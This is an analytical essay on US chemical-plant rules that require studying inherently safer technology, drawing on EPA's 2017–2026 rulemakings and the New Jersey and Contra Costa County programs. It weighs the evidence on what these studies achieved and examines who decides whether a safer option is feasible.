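# Why Requirements to Study Safer Alternatives Changed Little, and Whether AI Rules Would Repeat the Failure

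## What does a rule that demands study but not adoption ask of a company?

Some chemical-safety rules in the United States require companies to study less dangerous ways of running their plants but let them keep the plants as they are. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls the required study a safer technology and alternatives analysis (STAA). Contra Costa County in California has had a rule on safer options since 1999, and New Jersey has had one since 2005. The value of these rules is disputed, even within EPA, which added the requirement to federal regulations in 2017, dropped it in 2019, restored it in 2024 and proposed in February 2026 to drop most of it again. Lawmakers could write the same kind of rule for AI developers, and they would have about two decades of experience with chemical plants to draw on.

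### Hazard, risk and the order of preference

A hazard is a property or condition that can cause harm. For example, about 43 American refineries use hydrogen fluoride (HF) as the catalyst in alkylation, a step that joins small hydrocarbon molecules into an ingredient of high-octane gasoline. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the proposal to cut back the federal study, gives 30 parts per million of HF in air as a lethal concentration. That toxicity is the hazard, and it stays the same whether or not there is an accident.

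Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Between 2014 and 2023, EPA counted an average of 4.5 reportable accidents a year at about 139 facilities with HF processes of any kind, or roughly one accident per facility every thirty years. Phosgene, hydrogen sulfide and chlorine dioxide all had higher accident rates. These figures measure only likelihood, and we can learn little from a ten-year accident rate about a rare release that reaches a town. EPA also found that refineries with HF alkylation units had a worse record than HF sites in general, and that six of these 43 refineries accounted for 89 percent of the group's accident costs.

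A company can make a plant safer by shrinking the hazard, or by leaving the hazard alone and making a release less likely or less harmful. Engineers call an option inherently safer when it shrinks the hazard compared with another named option. The federal definition, in the eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), the online text of the regulations with later amendments, lists four ways to do this: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify. An alkylation unit can illustrate all four.

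Minimizing means keeping less of the dangerous substance, for instance by redesigning the vessels so that the unit holds fewer tons of acid at any moment. Substituting means using something less dangerous instead. Refineries have run alkylation on sulfuric acid, and EPA also lists ionic liquids and solid catalysts among the potentially safer replacements that refineries have used. Moderating means keeping the substance but in a milder form or under milder conditions. For example, a refinery can mix an additive into the HF that makes it less volatile, so that less of a leak forms an airborne cloud. Simplifying means removing parts that can fail or that people can misuse. Some HF units circulate the acid by gravity, which eliminates the circulation pump and the seals through which it could leak.

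Everything else is an add-on safeguard, a measure that leaves the hazard in place and guards against it. EPA divides these into three groups according to what they need in order to work:

- Passive measures need neither power nor people. A dike around a tank holds a spill simply by standing there.
- Active measures need energy and usually a signal. A sensor picks up vapor and sets off an alarm or closes a valve, provided that the sensor, the wiring and the valve all work that day.
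- Procedural measures need somebody to do the right thing, such as a crew that works through a checklist before start-up or stops filling a tank well short of the top.

The federal study ranks inherently safer options first, then passive, active and procedural ones, on the reasoning that each step down the list adds one more thing that can fail. This order is a rule of thumb. A well-kept shutdown system may well cut risk more than a token reduction in the stock of acid, and a company cannot work out from the ranking alone how much of one is worth how much of the other.

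### From the hazard review to the report

This section uses a refinery with an HF unit to illustrate what the 2024 federal text would require. The regulations call the company that runs the plant the "owner or operator," shortened here to "operator." All the federal rules discussed here belong to EPA's Risk Management Program, which covers any plant that holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical in a process. The threshold for HF is 1,000 pounds. The program sorts processes into three levels by the threat they pose to the surroundings, and the refinery's HF unit falls into Program 3, the level with the most duties.

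The work begins with the process hazard analysis, a periodic review in which a team goes through a process piece by piece, asks what could go wrong, and records what guards against it. Program 3 operators already do these reviews, so the study of safer options is an addition to them. The team must include people with expertise in the process, according to the regulation's text in *§68.67 Process hazard analysis*, a copy from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, noted that EPA also sought, in its 2022 draft, at least one member who works in the process and a record of that person's involvement.

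The team then lists its options in the order of preference. For the HF unit, the list might start with a different catalyst, followed by a smaller acid inventory, a new barrier, better detectors and a stricter start-up routine.

Under the federal text, the operator then determines for itself whether each inherently safer option is practicable at its plant, based on technical, economic and other considerations. Most rules of this kind contain a similar feasibility clause, which releases a company from an option it finds infeasible or impracticable.

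The operator must record the study's result and the methods used to reach it. If it adopts an inherently safer technology, it must also send EPA a description of the technology, according to the requirement as reproduced by J. J. Keller. Primatech says the purpose of collecting these summaries was to help other operators find safer options for their own processes. The operator must repeat the study when the hazard review is due again five years later.

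### Where the duty stops

A rule that ends at this point is an analysis-only mandate, a legal duty to study and document safer options with no duty to adopt any. Suppose the refinery seriously considers a different catalyst. EPA found estimates of between $50 million and $900 million for modifying or replacing an HF alkylation unit. If the team estimates that its own conversion would cost an amount in that range, judges it impracticable and records why, the refinery has met the mandate. It has also met the mandate if the team judges the conversion practicable but management decides against it.

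There is a theory behind that second case, though it sounds like a drafting oversight. According to Primatech's 2022 summary of the agency's position, EPA expected operators to adopt safer options without a mandate wherever those options were technically and economically practicable and reduced risk significantly. On this view, companies miss good options mainly because nobody has made them look, so requiring them to look is enough. But the requirement will produce only documents if companies mostly know their options already and decline them because of cost.

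An adoption duty goes further and obliges the company to put a safer option into practice, usually subject to conditions, most often that the option is feasible. Both kinds of rule therefore depend on a judgment of feasibility, but the consequences of that judgment differ. Under an analysis-only mandate, an operator can call an option feasible without having to adopt it. Under an adoption duty, calling it feasible may commit the operator to a large construction project, which gives it a reason to find the option infeasible or never to list it. EPA makes a version of this argument in its 2026 proposal, where it warns that duties to assess and implement may lead refineries with HF units to limit their consideration of the costlier options, even the more effective ones. The agency offers this as a possibility and cites no refinery that behaved this way. The worry is still plausible, and an adoption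 duty could in principle produce a less candid study.

EPA's estimates suggest that studying alternatives costs companies much less than adopting them. Removing the evaluation and practicability steps of the 2024 rule would save operators about $45 million a year, and removing the duty to implement would save them about $169 million.

### Contra Costa, New Jersey and the federal rules

Contra Costa County, which has several oil refineries on the eastern side of San Francisco Bay, passed the first and strictest of these rules in 1999. Its ordinance requires operators to adopt inherently safer options to the greatest extent feasible. New Jersey required only that companies study such options. In 2005 it required plants in its chemical sector to review inherently safer technology, and in 2008 it extended the requirement to every plant under its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, the state's accident-prevention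 law.

EPA had considered the idea earlier than either. In 1995, while drafting the original Risk Management Program, the agency asked for comments on requiring inherently safer technology, but it left the requirement out of the rule it issued in 1996. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017) added the study to the process hazard analysis for Program 3 processes in paper, petroleum and coal products, and chemical manufacturing. Operators in those industries would have had to evaluate safer options and document whether the inherently safer ones were practicable, but they would not have had to adopt any.

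In the end, companies did not have to study safer alternatives either. They had until 2021 or 2022 to comply with the main provisions, according to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, but EPA under the first Trump administration rescinded the study requirement in December 2019. EPA justified the repeal by arguing that places with similar programs had accident rates no better than the country as a whole. By 2022, it had decided that New Jersey's accident counts were too low to support any conclusion.

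EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2022) proposed to bring the study back, and the final rule of March 2024 did so in three tiers. First, plants must study safer options for all Program 3 processes in petroleum and coal products and in chemical manufacturing. Second, a smaller group must also formally assess whether inherently safer options are practicable. This group includes plants within a mile of another covered plant in those two industries, refineries with HF alkylation, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard review. Third, the same group must then adopt something. EPA's web page for the rule, *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*, describes this last tier as implementing reliable safeguard measures "in some cases".

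An operator in the smaller group can meet the 2024 rule's duty to adopt a safeguard with one practicable passive measure, an inherently safer one, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces risk at least as much as a passive measure would. A refinery could therefore comply by building a blast wall and keep all its HF. The rule still requires only analysis of inherently safer options, so citing it as a federal duty to adopt safer technology overstates it.

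Few plants would face even that. EPA puts the smaller group at 662 facilities, out of 11,510 in the whole program in 2023. Those 662 had 91 of the 335 accidents with effects beyond the fence between 2014 and 2023. In its 2026 proposal, the agency treats this as a reason to drop the special duties, since most such accidents happened at other facilities. The same figures could as easily support keeping the duties, because under 6 percent of the facilities had 27 percent of the accidents. However, some of that excess arises because having an accident is one way a facility enters the group.

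The 2024 rule took effect in May of that year, but operators have until May 10, 2027 to comply with its provisions on safer options and until May 10, 2028 to update the risk management plans they file with EPA. Several states and industry groups challenged the rule in court. In March 2025 the court granted EPA's request to pause the litigation, according to the alert on Mondaq, and the next day EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin announced that the agency would reconsider the rule.

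The resulting proposal, which Zeldin signed on February 10, 2026, would remove the adoption duty and the practicability assessment and end the study for existing plants. It would keep only an initial evaluation of safer options for newly designed and built Program 3 processes, in any industry. There is an engineering case for limiting the study to new processes because, as industry groups had argued in earlier rounds, a company can change a design far more cheaply than a built plant. EPA also points to the general fall in reportable accidents, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, and holds that owners and operators are in the best position to decide whether a safer alternative is appropriate. Where a plant's prevention program fails, the agency would seek safer technology through enforcement, one site at a time. The fall in accidents shows that plants were getting safer without a federal study,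 but not what a study would have added, because federal law had not yet required any plant to do one.

EPA had not issued a final version of the proposal by the autumn of 2026, and under the regulations as they stood on June 4, 2026, the federal duty binds nobody until May 10, 2027. If EPA finishes its revision before then, existing plants will have avoided the study for a second time without it ever having applied to them. Most of the evidence on how such rules work in practice comes from one state and one county.

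## What changed in the plants that had to study safer options?

New Jersey is a better place to look for the effect of study alone than Contra Costa, which also requires its plants to adopt feasible options. A New Jersey plant must review its safer options, judge which are feasible and give a schedule for any it decides to adopt. It must repeat the review at least every five years.

When the state extended this duty to all its covered plants in 2008, Lisa Jackson, who ran its environment department, predicted "a tremendous impact," according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Mandates Safety Reviews for Facilities with Hazardous Chemicals* (2008). She reasoned that a company that had considered and rejected a safety upgrade would be liable if something later went wrong, which would push many companies to change. A spokesman for the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, expected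 no such effect, saying that companies already considered these options and now had to spend a great deal of time documenting that they did.

### What the plants reported

New Jersey has published two counts of the changes plants made after studying safer options. The later count, in the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022), covers 91 reports that plants filed between 2016 and mid-2021. Of these plants, 37 had adopted or scheduled at least one additional measure, for a total of 118 measures. The other 54, about three in five of all the plants, reported no additional measures.

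The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary* (2010) gives the earlier count, which covers 85 reports filed from August 2008 on. In that round, 41 plants adopted or scheduled 143 measures. In the table, which compares the two rounds, "adopting" includes scheduling.

| Sector | Reports, first round | Plants adopting | Measures | Reports, 2016–2021 | Plants adopting | Measures |
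|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 41 | 18 | 77 | 27 | 16 | 65 |
| Food (ammonia refrigeration) | 14 | 9 | 35 | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| Water and wastewater | 13 | 7 | 15 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Power generation | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Petroleum refineries | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 7 | 4 | 9 | 34 | 12 | 32 |
| Total | 85 | 41 | 143 | 91 | 37 | 118 |

(The state's own table for the first round gives refineries ten measures, but its text gives six, and only six fits the total.)

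Chemical plants filed 30 percent of the later reports and accounted for 55 percent of the measures. Data for the other sectors are limited. One plant in the "other" group reported 17 measures, more than the group's other eleven adopters combined. The state also grouped plants differently in the two rounds. In 2010 its chemical group included chemical wholesalers and makers of rubber and plastics, but by 2022 it put warehouses, packaging plants and blending sites under "other." Some of the apparent fall from 41 chemical plants to 27 may therefore be due to relabelling.

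Nobody can tell from these counts how many measures were built, because the state counts finished and scheduled measures together. *Inherently Safer Technology Implementation* (Atay and Komosinsky, 2012), a conference paper by two New Jersey officials, described all 143 first-round measures as implemented, which goes further than the state's summary did two years earlier.

The counts should at least exclude equipment that plants had before the review, if the plants followed the state's guidance. In that guidance, the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection requires separate lists of the inherently safer technologies already present, those newly identified, and those selected for adoption.

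It is harder to know whether the plants would have made the changes anyway. The state describes the measures as results of the reviews, but it relies on the companies' own reports and did not compare these plants with similar ones in states without the rule. Over five years, many plants will update their computer controls or add a few detectors even if no one makes them study alternatives. Plants also had ideas from other safety reviews. Several chemical plants with nothing new to report said they had already adopted measures from earlier hazard reviews and risk assessments, as well as from earlier studies of safer options. The rule may have caused some of the 118 measures, but crediting it with all of them is the most favorable reading.

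### Add-on safeguards under an inherently safer label

The state calls all 118 measures inherently safer technology. It describes only some of them, and few of those would meet the federal definition.

The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's 2022 review gives 29 examples, counting each type of change once per sector. They fall into these groups.

| Type | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
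| Inherently safer | Seal-less pumps; removal of unnecessary piping and equipment at food plants; removal of surplus equipment at a refinery after rerouting process streams | 3 |
| Passive | Corrosion-resistant pipe metal; more reliable heat exchangers; better metal and tube design in heat exchangers; secondary containment | 4 |
| Active | Leak detectors, monitors and alarms (5); controls, interlocks and automatic shutdown (6); ventilation (2); foam suppression, water deluge and a gas scrubber (3); backup power (1) | 17 |
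| Procedural | Uniform pipe labels; a dedicated staging area for listed substances; better emergency communications | 3 |
| Unclear | Three reactors replaced with updated vessels; propane forklifts replaced with intrinsically safe ones | 2 |

Of the 29 examples, 24 are add-on safeguards. Installing a seal-less pump or removing surplus pipe qualifies as inherently safer because it eliminates a part that could leak. A deluge system leaves the whole stock of the chemical in place and sprays water if some escapes. The new reactors might belong in any group, depending on what changed inside them. The new forklifts remove a fuel and perhaps a source of ignition from the warehouse but do not affect the substances stored there.

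Another engineer could sort some of these differently. Better metal, for instance, makes the equipment itself less likely to fail, so one might call it simplification instead of a passive safeguard. Moving all three examples of sturdier equipment and both unclear ones into the inherently safer group would bring that group to eight, and the other 21 of the 29 would still be add-ons.

The 29 examples are not a random sample of the 118 measures, so the true proportion could be higher or lower. But the state calls several of them "significant," and an agency that wanted to show what its rule had achieved would have had good reason to mention a plant that had halved its stock of a toxic gas. The state mentions no such plant in its later review. The first-round examples were also mostly add-ons, including warning labels, a thermal imaging camera, closed-circuit television and a station for simulator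 training.

A leak detector can still save lives, but federal rules already require Program 3 plants to consider engineering and administrative controls, including detectors and alarms, in the ordinary hazard review. The study of safer options was supposed to make plants also ask whether they needed the hazard at all. Judging by the examples that the state chose to publish, plants mostly kept the hazard and improved their protection against it.

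### The plants that dropped a substance

The most discouraging result in the 2022 review is that no plant had completely eliminated a listed substance as a direct result of its own review. This would still be true if a plant had cut its stock by nine-tenths or eliminated a substance for some other reason.

It also comes from a late round of reviews. The state had regulated most of these plants for many years, so the report was at least their second or third review, and they had probably already made any cheap substitutions. The first round is therefore a fairer test of what a study can find, and its results were somewhat better. Two water-treatment plants replaced chlorine with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach. A chemical plant stopped storing acetylene in bulk and began making it on site, and another planned to greatly reduce its chlorine stock in the same way.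 A water plant planned to replace anhydrous ammonia with ammonia dissolved in water.

All of these changes reduce the hazard, as the rule intended, but they were rare. Two of the 85 plants, both water plants, eliminated a listed substance entirely. None of the 41 chemical plants or four refineries did. One refinery, which used HF for alkylation, said it would investigate a solid catalyst and reported that its other alternatives, sulfuric acid and a less volatile form of HF, were too costly.

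The rule's biggest successes are also the most likely to be missing from its results, because the state's program covers a plant only while it holds enough of a listed substance. A plant that gets rid of the substance can leave the program and need not file again. Both water plants that gave up chlorine left, as the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection recorded in 2010, but they appear in the count because they had filed a report first. If a plant makes the change between two reviews, or to avoid the next one, the state may never receive a report that mentions it.

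One such change happened in June 2007, too early for the state's first-round count, which starts with reports from August 2008. Ahead of the new rule, a Schweitzer-Mauduit paper mill in Spotswood, ranked sixth among the state's most dangerous facilities, stopped shipping and storing chlorine and switched to chlorine dioxide, which it could generate as needed. The chlorine had arrived through town in 90-ton rail cars, and according to Claims Journal, the mill's worst-case accident could have endangered more than a million people within 14 miles. The timing suggests that the coming rule had some influence, but the article quotes nobody from the company on its reasons. If the rule did prompt the switch, it may have removed more danger there than all the leak detectors in both summaries.

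The published figures give only net totals, not the number of plants that left, so they don't show how common such cases are. The state started with 89 covered plants in 2008. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Annual TCPA Fee Schedule Report for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* lists 88 plants in October 2022 and 89 a year later. Each count includes one plant that had temporarily stopped using its listed substance. The steady total could mean that few plants left or that new ones replaced those that did.

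If the 91 reports from 2016 to mid-2021 came from 91 different plants, as the heading of the state's table implies, at least three of those plants were no longer registered in October 2022. They may have switched to something safer, cut their stock below the threshold, or closed. Only the first two would be successes for the rule, because a plant might close for reasons unrelated to safety.

The same fee report contains a more promising indicator than a count of safety measures, which gives a pipe label the same weight as a substitution. The state bases part of its fee on how much of each dangerous substance a plant holds, so every year it adds up all inventories in "hazard units," each equal to one threshold quantity. The total rose roughly 5 percent, from about 43,500 units in October 2022 to about 45,800 in October 2023. A single year's change is weak evidence about a rule that was then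 fifteen years old, and one new plant could account for the whole increase. But annual totals going back to 2008, with the effect of plants entering or leaving the total separated out, would show whether the stock of dangerous substances had shrunk.

### Why accident rates cannot settle it

EPA tried to judge study requirements by comparing accident rates nationwide with rates in places that had some or all of the elements of the federal requirements. When it repealed the first federal study requirement, it concluded from this comparison that state-level requirements "have not been effective at improving accidental release prevention rates" (EPA 2019). The agency added that a blanket duty might even harm safety if a plant with a good prevention program had to divert money from another safety measure to pay for the study.

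EPA later gave up this inference for New Jersey, where reportable accidents are too rare to support it. The national program has 81 to 147 a year across some 11,500 facilities, or one for every 80 to 140 facilities. At that rate, New Jersey's 88 or so plants would have about one accident a year in total. This estimate is rough because New Jersey also regulates some substances that EPA does not. With an average of one a year, chance alone would produce no accidents in 37 percent of years, one in 37 percent and two in 18 percent. The count would therefore be two or fewer in more than nine years out of ten, even if nothing at the plants changed.

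If the rule worked extremely well and cut accidents by half, the expected number over ten years would fall from ten to five. An analyst who wanted no more than a 5 percent chance of mistaking luck for an effect would need to see four or fewer accidents in the decade. A rule that halved accidents would produce a count that low only 44 percent of the time. If the rule cut accidents by a fifth, which would still be a good result for a requirement to write a report, the chance of detecting the effect in ten years would be about 10 percent.

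EPA's 2019 result is therefore about what one would expect whether or not such rules worked. The later reversal was right, but it only removes a piece of evidence against the rule without adding any in favor.

More years of data alone would not fix the comparison. The national program includes farm-supply dealers, food plants and warehouses as well as refineries, so a place with an unusually large share of chemical plants might have a higher accident rate than the nation even if its rule had prevented many accidents. Comparing each place with its own past, or comparing only similar plants, would avoid some of this difficulty.

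Accident counts are also a poor measure of whether inherently safer technology works, because the worst accidents are rare. UAW (2023), the American car workers' union, gave EPA the example of an event that would kill 1,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. There is a 98 percent chance that it does not happen over two decades. A regulator who judged by the record would probably see twenty years without the accident, whether or not a new rule had cut the risk to a tenth. A plant that gives up its chlorine may therefore become safer without any change in its accident count.

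The data also have gaps. When EPA proposed in 2022 to tie extra duties to a plant's accident history, it acknowledged that some companies might avoid the duties by not reporting accidents. It hoped that hiding accidents would be harder if workers and neighbors had better access to information.

### The national fall in accidents

Reportable accidents fell 45 percent nationally between 2014 and 2023, according to EPA's 2026 proposal. That is a fair point against the claim that progress requires a federal duty to study safer options.

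However, the national fall in accidents does not show whether the state rules failed or helped. New Jersey's plants are equivalent to less than 1 percent of the facilities in the national program. Even if the state's rule had prevented every accident there, it would have lowered the national total by only about one a year, and the total actually fell by 66.

The trend was already in dispute in 2020, when petitioners who wanted the repealed federal measures back argued that EPA had overstated the yearly decline by using outdated data and undercounting accidents, according to the agency's reply (EPA, 2020). UAW tested accident rates from 2004 to 2015 using Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how consistently a figure rises or falls over time on a scale from minus 1 to plus 1. The result was minus 0.091, a very slight downward tendency. If there were no trend, a tendency at least that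 strong would turn up by chance about 68 percent of the time. This does not conflict with EPA's figures, which mostly cover later years. Like EPA's 2019 comparison, the union's test could miss a modest decline, because it uses only twelve yearly figures.

In its 2026 proposal, EPA says it wants to remove burdens where there is "not specific data available" to show that its standards reduce accidents. That is a reasonable test for a rule that has applied to thousands of plants for years. But the federal study requirement could not have passed it, because it has never applied to any plant. Judging by the numbers above, ten years of accident data would probably not reveal even a large effect from New Jersey's requirement. Whichever side has to prove its case from accident counts will lose, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

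### How little is "little"?

The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection says on its program page, *Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act (TCPA) Program*, that the reviews successfully identified "cost effective and technically feasible alternatives at many facilities." That is true if any added measure counts as an alternative. Between 40 and 50 percent of plants reported something new in each round, even after decades of regulation, and some of the new detectors and shutdown systems have presumably made leaks smaller or rarer.

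The view that the requirement "achieved little" looks mostly right, judged by what the study was meant to add. The state recorded two complete eliminations in the first round, none in the later one, and a handful of real reductions. Most of the examples it chose to publish were safeguards that left the hazard itself unchanged. My main reservation concerns the plants that left, because a small number of sites account for so much of the danger that a few more cases like Spotswood, if the rule caused them, would change this assessment considerably. The evidence doesn't show whether the rule did much to reduce accidents.

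The plants that changed nothing gave fairly similar reasons. Many chemical manufacturers reported that their listed substance had no feasible alternative and that they had already reduced their stocks as far as possible. Water plants said that the common substitutes for chlorine worked less well or brought other problems. A few plants of various kinds had found further measures but rejected them, mainly for economic reasons. These reasons may all be accurate, but in each case the company that would have had to pay for the change also judged whether it was feasible.

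## Who decides that a safer option is not feasible?

In New Jersey, the company decides whether a safer option is feasible, and it need not adopt even the options it calls feasible. Contra Costa County also lets the company judge first, but the company then has to convince the county. This difference matters more than the definitions of "feasible," which are nearly the same everywhere.

### The definitions

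*Chapter 450-8*, Contra Costa County's ordinance as amended in 2014, defines a feasible option as one "capable of being accomplished in a successful manner within a reasonable period of time." The judgment must take account of economic, environmental, legal, social and technological factors.

EPA used the word "practicable" in its 2017 rule and again in 2024, but defined it by the same five factors and the same "reasonable time" limit. It added that the environmental factors include transferred risks, which are new dangers that a change creates elsewhere. For example, a plant that replaces one large tank with frequent deliveries moves some of the danger onto the road. New Jersey's definition also depends on whether the plant can carry out the option successfully, given environmental, public health and safety, legal, technological and economic factors.

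None of these definitions assigns weights to the factors or specifies how many years count as "reasonable." If an option is legal, technically sound and good for the neighbors but expensive, the definitions don't settle whether the expense should rule it out. Two honest engineers could apply the same definition to the same option and disagree, so the result depends on who decides.

| Rule | What the company must produce to reject an inherently safer option | Who has the last word on feasibility | What follows if the option is feasible |
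|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | A written justification that evaluates the listed factors | The company | The company may still decline it |
| EPA, 2017 | A record of its finding | The company | The company may still decline it |
| EPA, 2024 | A record of its finding and its methods | The company | The company may still decline it, but must adopt some safeguard |
| Contra Costa County | Enough evidence to satisfy the county | The county health department or, on appeal, the Board of Supervisors | The company must adopt it |

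### Lower profits and higher costs

Contra Costa's ordinance also bars a company from basing a claim that an inherently safer option is infeasible "solely on evidence of reduced profits or increased costs." The county's Board of Supervisors enacted this limit in June 2014, and the City of Richmond, which has its own ordinance for plants inside the city, adopted the same wording two weeks later.

The county had a similar limit long before that. According to Contra Costa Health, the department that enforces the ordinance, the duty to document why a safer option is impractical dates to an amendment in 2000. The amended text barred claims of "financial infeasibility" based only on lower profits or higher costs. A company also had to show that the financial impact was "sufficiently severe" to make the option impractical.

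Contra Costa County considered revising the wording after a pipe failed at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012 and the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, recommended a stronger ordinance. The county's reply to the board, *Report to the CWS/ISO Ad Hoc and the City of Richmond Committee*, quoted the limit on cost claims as existing law. A 2013 draft of the amendments, the county's *Chapter 450-8 Risk Management*, would have made that limit much stricter. A company claiming that a safer option cost too much would have had to show that the option would make it "financially unsustainable" to keep running the process unit, the part of the plant in question.

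The supervisors enacted neither the draft's test nor the older "sufficiently severe" test, so the ordinance does not state how much financial harm would make a safer option infeasible. Since 2014 it has barred companies from relying "solely" on cost, but a company that adds a modest technical difficulty to its cost figures is no longer doing so.

The county's guidance fills most of this gap. Contra Costa Health's *Inherently Safer Systems Analysis* (2024) lets a company reject a safer option because of cost only if the process unit "can no longer be financially operated." The department lists the same five considerations as the 2013 draft: capital investment, product quality, manufacturing costs, operability, and the cost of demolition and cleanup. The test that the supervisors left out of the ordinance survives in the guidance, where it probably carries less legal weight. The department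 presents its list as help in applying the ordinance's definition, and a company could argue that the definition mentions economic factors but sets no such threshold.

Even the strict test depends on where the company draws the boundary of the business. Communities for a Better Environment, a Californian environmental group, and three other organizations raised this problem in *Comment on the Proposed “Inherently Safer Systems” (ISS) Revision* (2013). A refinery's units feed one another and earn a profit together, so any one of them might look unsustainable when analyzed alone. The groups wanted companies to show the profitability of the whole facility. The 2024 guidance still refers to the process unit.

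### The other grounds for refusal

Cost is only one of ten grounds on which Contra Costa Health lets a company reject a safer option. The department adapted them from EPA guidance and from a 1994 federal instruction on when an employer may decline safety recommendations. Some are hard to object to, such as that the analysis behind the option contains factual errors, or that the option would break the law or conflict with good engineering practice.

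Other grounds for rejecting an option leave more to judgment. A company can cite noise, traffic or an ugly view that the community would not accept, or a license agreement that it cannot modify, although it presumably signed that agreement. It can also argue that the option is unnecessary because a major accident could not reasonably occur, or because a different inherently safer option would reduce the hazard sufficiently. The department defines sufficient hazard reduction as making the accident in question no longer likely, which is a standard of risk rather than hazard.

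A company may also refuse an option because it would shrink the hazard but raise the overall risk, or because some other measure would reduce risk more. On the second ground, a refinery could keep all its acid if it showed that barriers and detectors would cut risk more than reducing the stock would. This might well be the right decision, but it has little to do with whether the refinery *can* reduce its stock, which is what "feasible" ordinarily means.

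The company has to prove its case, whichever of these grounds it uses. The department expects background information, calculations and reasons, and for claims about risk, a documented comparison of the plant with and without the change. If a qualitative comparison ends in a tie, the company should do a quantitative one. A company that doubts its justification can consult the department, which should give its decision and reasoning in writing.

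If an audit or inspection shows that a company has not complied, the department can require changes. The company or anyone else can appeal to the Board of Supervisors, so a neighbor who thinks the department accepted a weak excuse can challenge it. Few people outside a company can do this under a mandate that requires only analysis.

But the department does not have to use this power. In the ordinance's original text, Contra Costa County described every instruction to the department as "discretionary and permissive and not mandatory." Communities for a Better Environment and its co-signers complained in 2013 that the draft did not specify what would happen if a company's study failed to satisfy the department. The general procedure for audits and appeals partly addresses this complaint because it leads to a binding decision, but only if the department starts it.

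### One conversion under every rule

An invented case shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a refinery's team considers converting its HF alkylation unit to sulfuric acid. The work would cost $200 million and take three years. The unit would remain profitable but earn a third less, and the new catalyst would bring more trucks through a nearby town.

In New Jersey, the company itself could rule out the conversion. It could call the conversion economically infeasible and explain why in its report, or call it feasible and still decline it.

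The study requirement in EPA's 2017 rule would have worked the same way if it had applied to any plant. Under the 2024 rule, the refinery would have to assess whether the conversion is practicable. It could find that a third of the unit's earnings is too much to lose, record its methods, and meet its duty to adopt a safeguard by building a blast wall. Under the 2026 proposal, the refinery would not have to make this assessment, because the unit already exists.

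In Contra Costa County, losing a third of the unit's earnings would not be enough to show that the conversion is infeasible. The ordinance does not accept lower profits as the sole basis for that claim, and the claim would also fail the test in the guidance because the unit could still operate at a profit. The refinery would need another reason. It could argue that the truck traffic would be unacceptable to the town, or that moving so much acid by road would raise the overall risk. The county would then have to decide whether it believed the refinery's comparison, and the refinery could reject the conversion only if the county agreed.

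If the alkylation unit had barely broken even before the conversion, the refinery might pass the financial test too, no matter how much the whole refinery was earning.

### Options that never reach the list

A regulator can overrule a finding of infeasibility only if the company has made one. Under all of these rules, the company's team draws up the list of options, so the company does not have to justify leaving out an alternative that nobody on the team mentions.

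Contra Costa's rules let companies rule out some options before anyone judges whether they are feasible. For existing processes, Contra Costa Health requires companies to consider inherently safer systems only where a major accident could reasonably occur, and each company sets its own method for deciding where that is. The threshold depends on how severe the accident could be. If someone could die, the team should at least discuss whether to study safer systems, even if nothing similar has ever happened in the industry. If the worst outcome is $500,000 of damage on the site, the team can generally skip the study unless such an accident has already happened there.

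The ordinance's definition of inherently safer systems is also circular. Contra Costa County defines them as "feasible alternative equipment, processes, materials, lay-outs, and procedures" that reduce the risk of a major accident by modifying the process. Under a literal reading, an alternative that the team thinks infeasible is not an inherently safer system, so the company would have no duty to justify rejecting it. The guidance avoids this result by calling for a list of the systems that companies considered but did not implement, with the grounds for each, but this works only for options the team discussed and wrote down.

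Communities for a Better Environment and the other groups noticed a similar weakness in the rule for when a study is required. The draft required a study after an accident only if the investigation recommended a major change, and the companies usually wrote the recommendations. The groups had heard that the county had never investigated a refinery accident itself. The supervisors kept this rule in 2014 but also required a study of every existing process every five years, which a company cannot avoid by recommending no major changes.

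Delay can also remove safer options. The groups objected that a company could build a new process before anyone reviewed its study, and that the money already committed would then count against changing it. They cited the Phillips 66 refinery in Rodeo, which wanted to expand its pressurized storage of liquefied petroleum gas. County staff and Communities for a Better Environment had both asked whether cooled storage would be inherently safer, and the groups feared that the refinery might install the tanks before anyone had an answer. The final ordinance requires companies to do the study during design and to notify the county as soon as the report is complete, but it does not require them to wait for the county's approval before they build.

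Nicholas Ashford, a professor of technology and policy at MIT, offered a deeper explanation for short lists. In *The Encouragement of Technological Change for Preventing Chemical Accidents* (1993), a report for EPA, he and his colleagues argued that firms tend to look for improvements near the technology they already know. A hazard review encourages this habit. A team that spends weeks reviewing an HF unit pipe by pipe will have plenty of ideas about valves and detectors but little occasion to ask how other refineries make the same ingredient without HF.

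Ashford's remedy was a separate technology options analysis. The firm looks for other ways of doing the same job, including those used by other companies or industries, and compares them with its own process, rather than asking what could go wrong with that process. The firm needs people who know the alternatives, and they may well work outside the firm. In *Encouraging Inherently Safer Production in European Firms* (2000), Ashford and Gerard Zwetsloot described trying this approach with companies in the Netherlands and Greece. They concluded that a firm needs the willingness and the opportunity to change as well as the capability.

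New Jersey's reports support Ashford only in part. The plants mostly adopted small improvements to existing equipment, as he would have predicted, but some had also listed radical alternatives. The refinery that used HF considered sulfuric acid and a solid catalyst. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection says several food plants keep identifying carbon dioxide systems that could replace their ammonia refrigeration. A wider search would have changed little in these cases, because the team found the radical alternative and the company turned it down. These alternatives are well known in their industries, though. A wider search might matter more for a specialty chemical maker that reports no feasible substitute for its main ingredient, because few people outside the company could name one.

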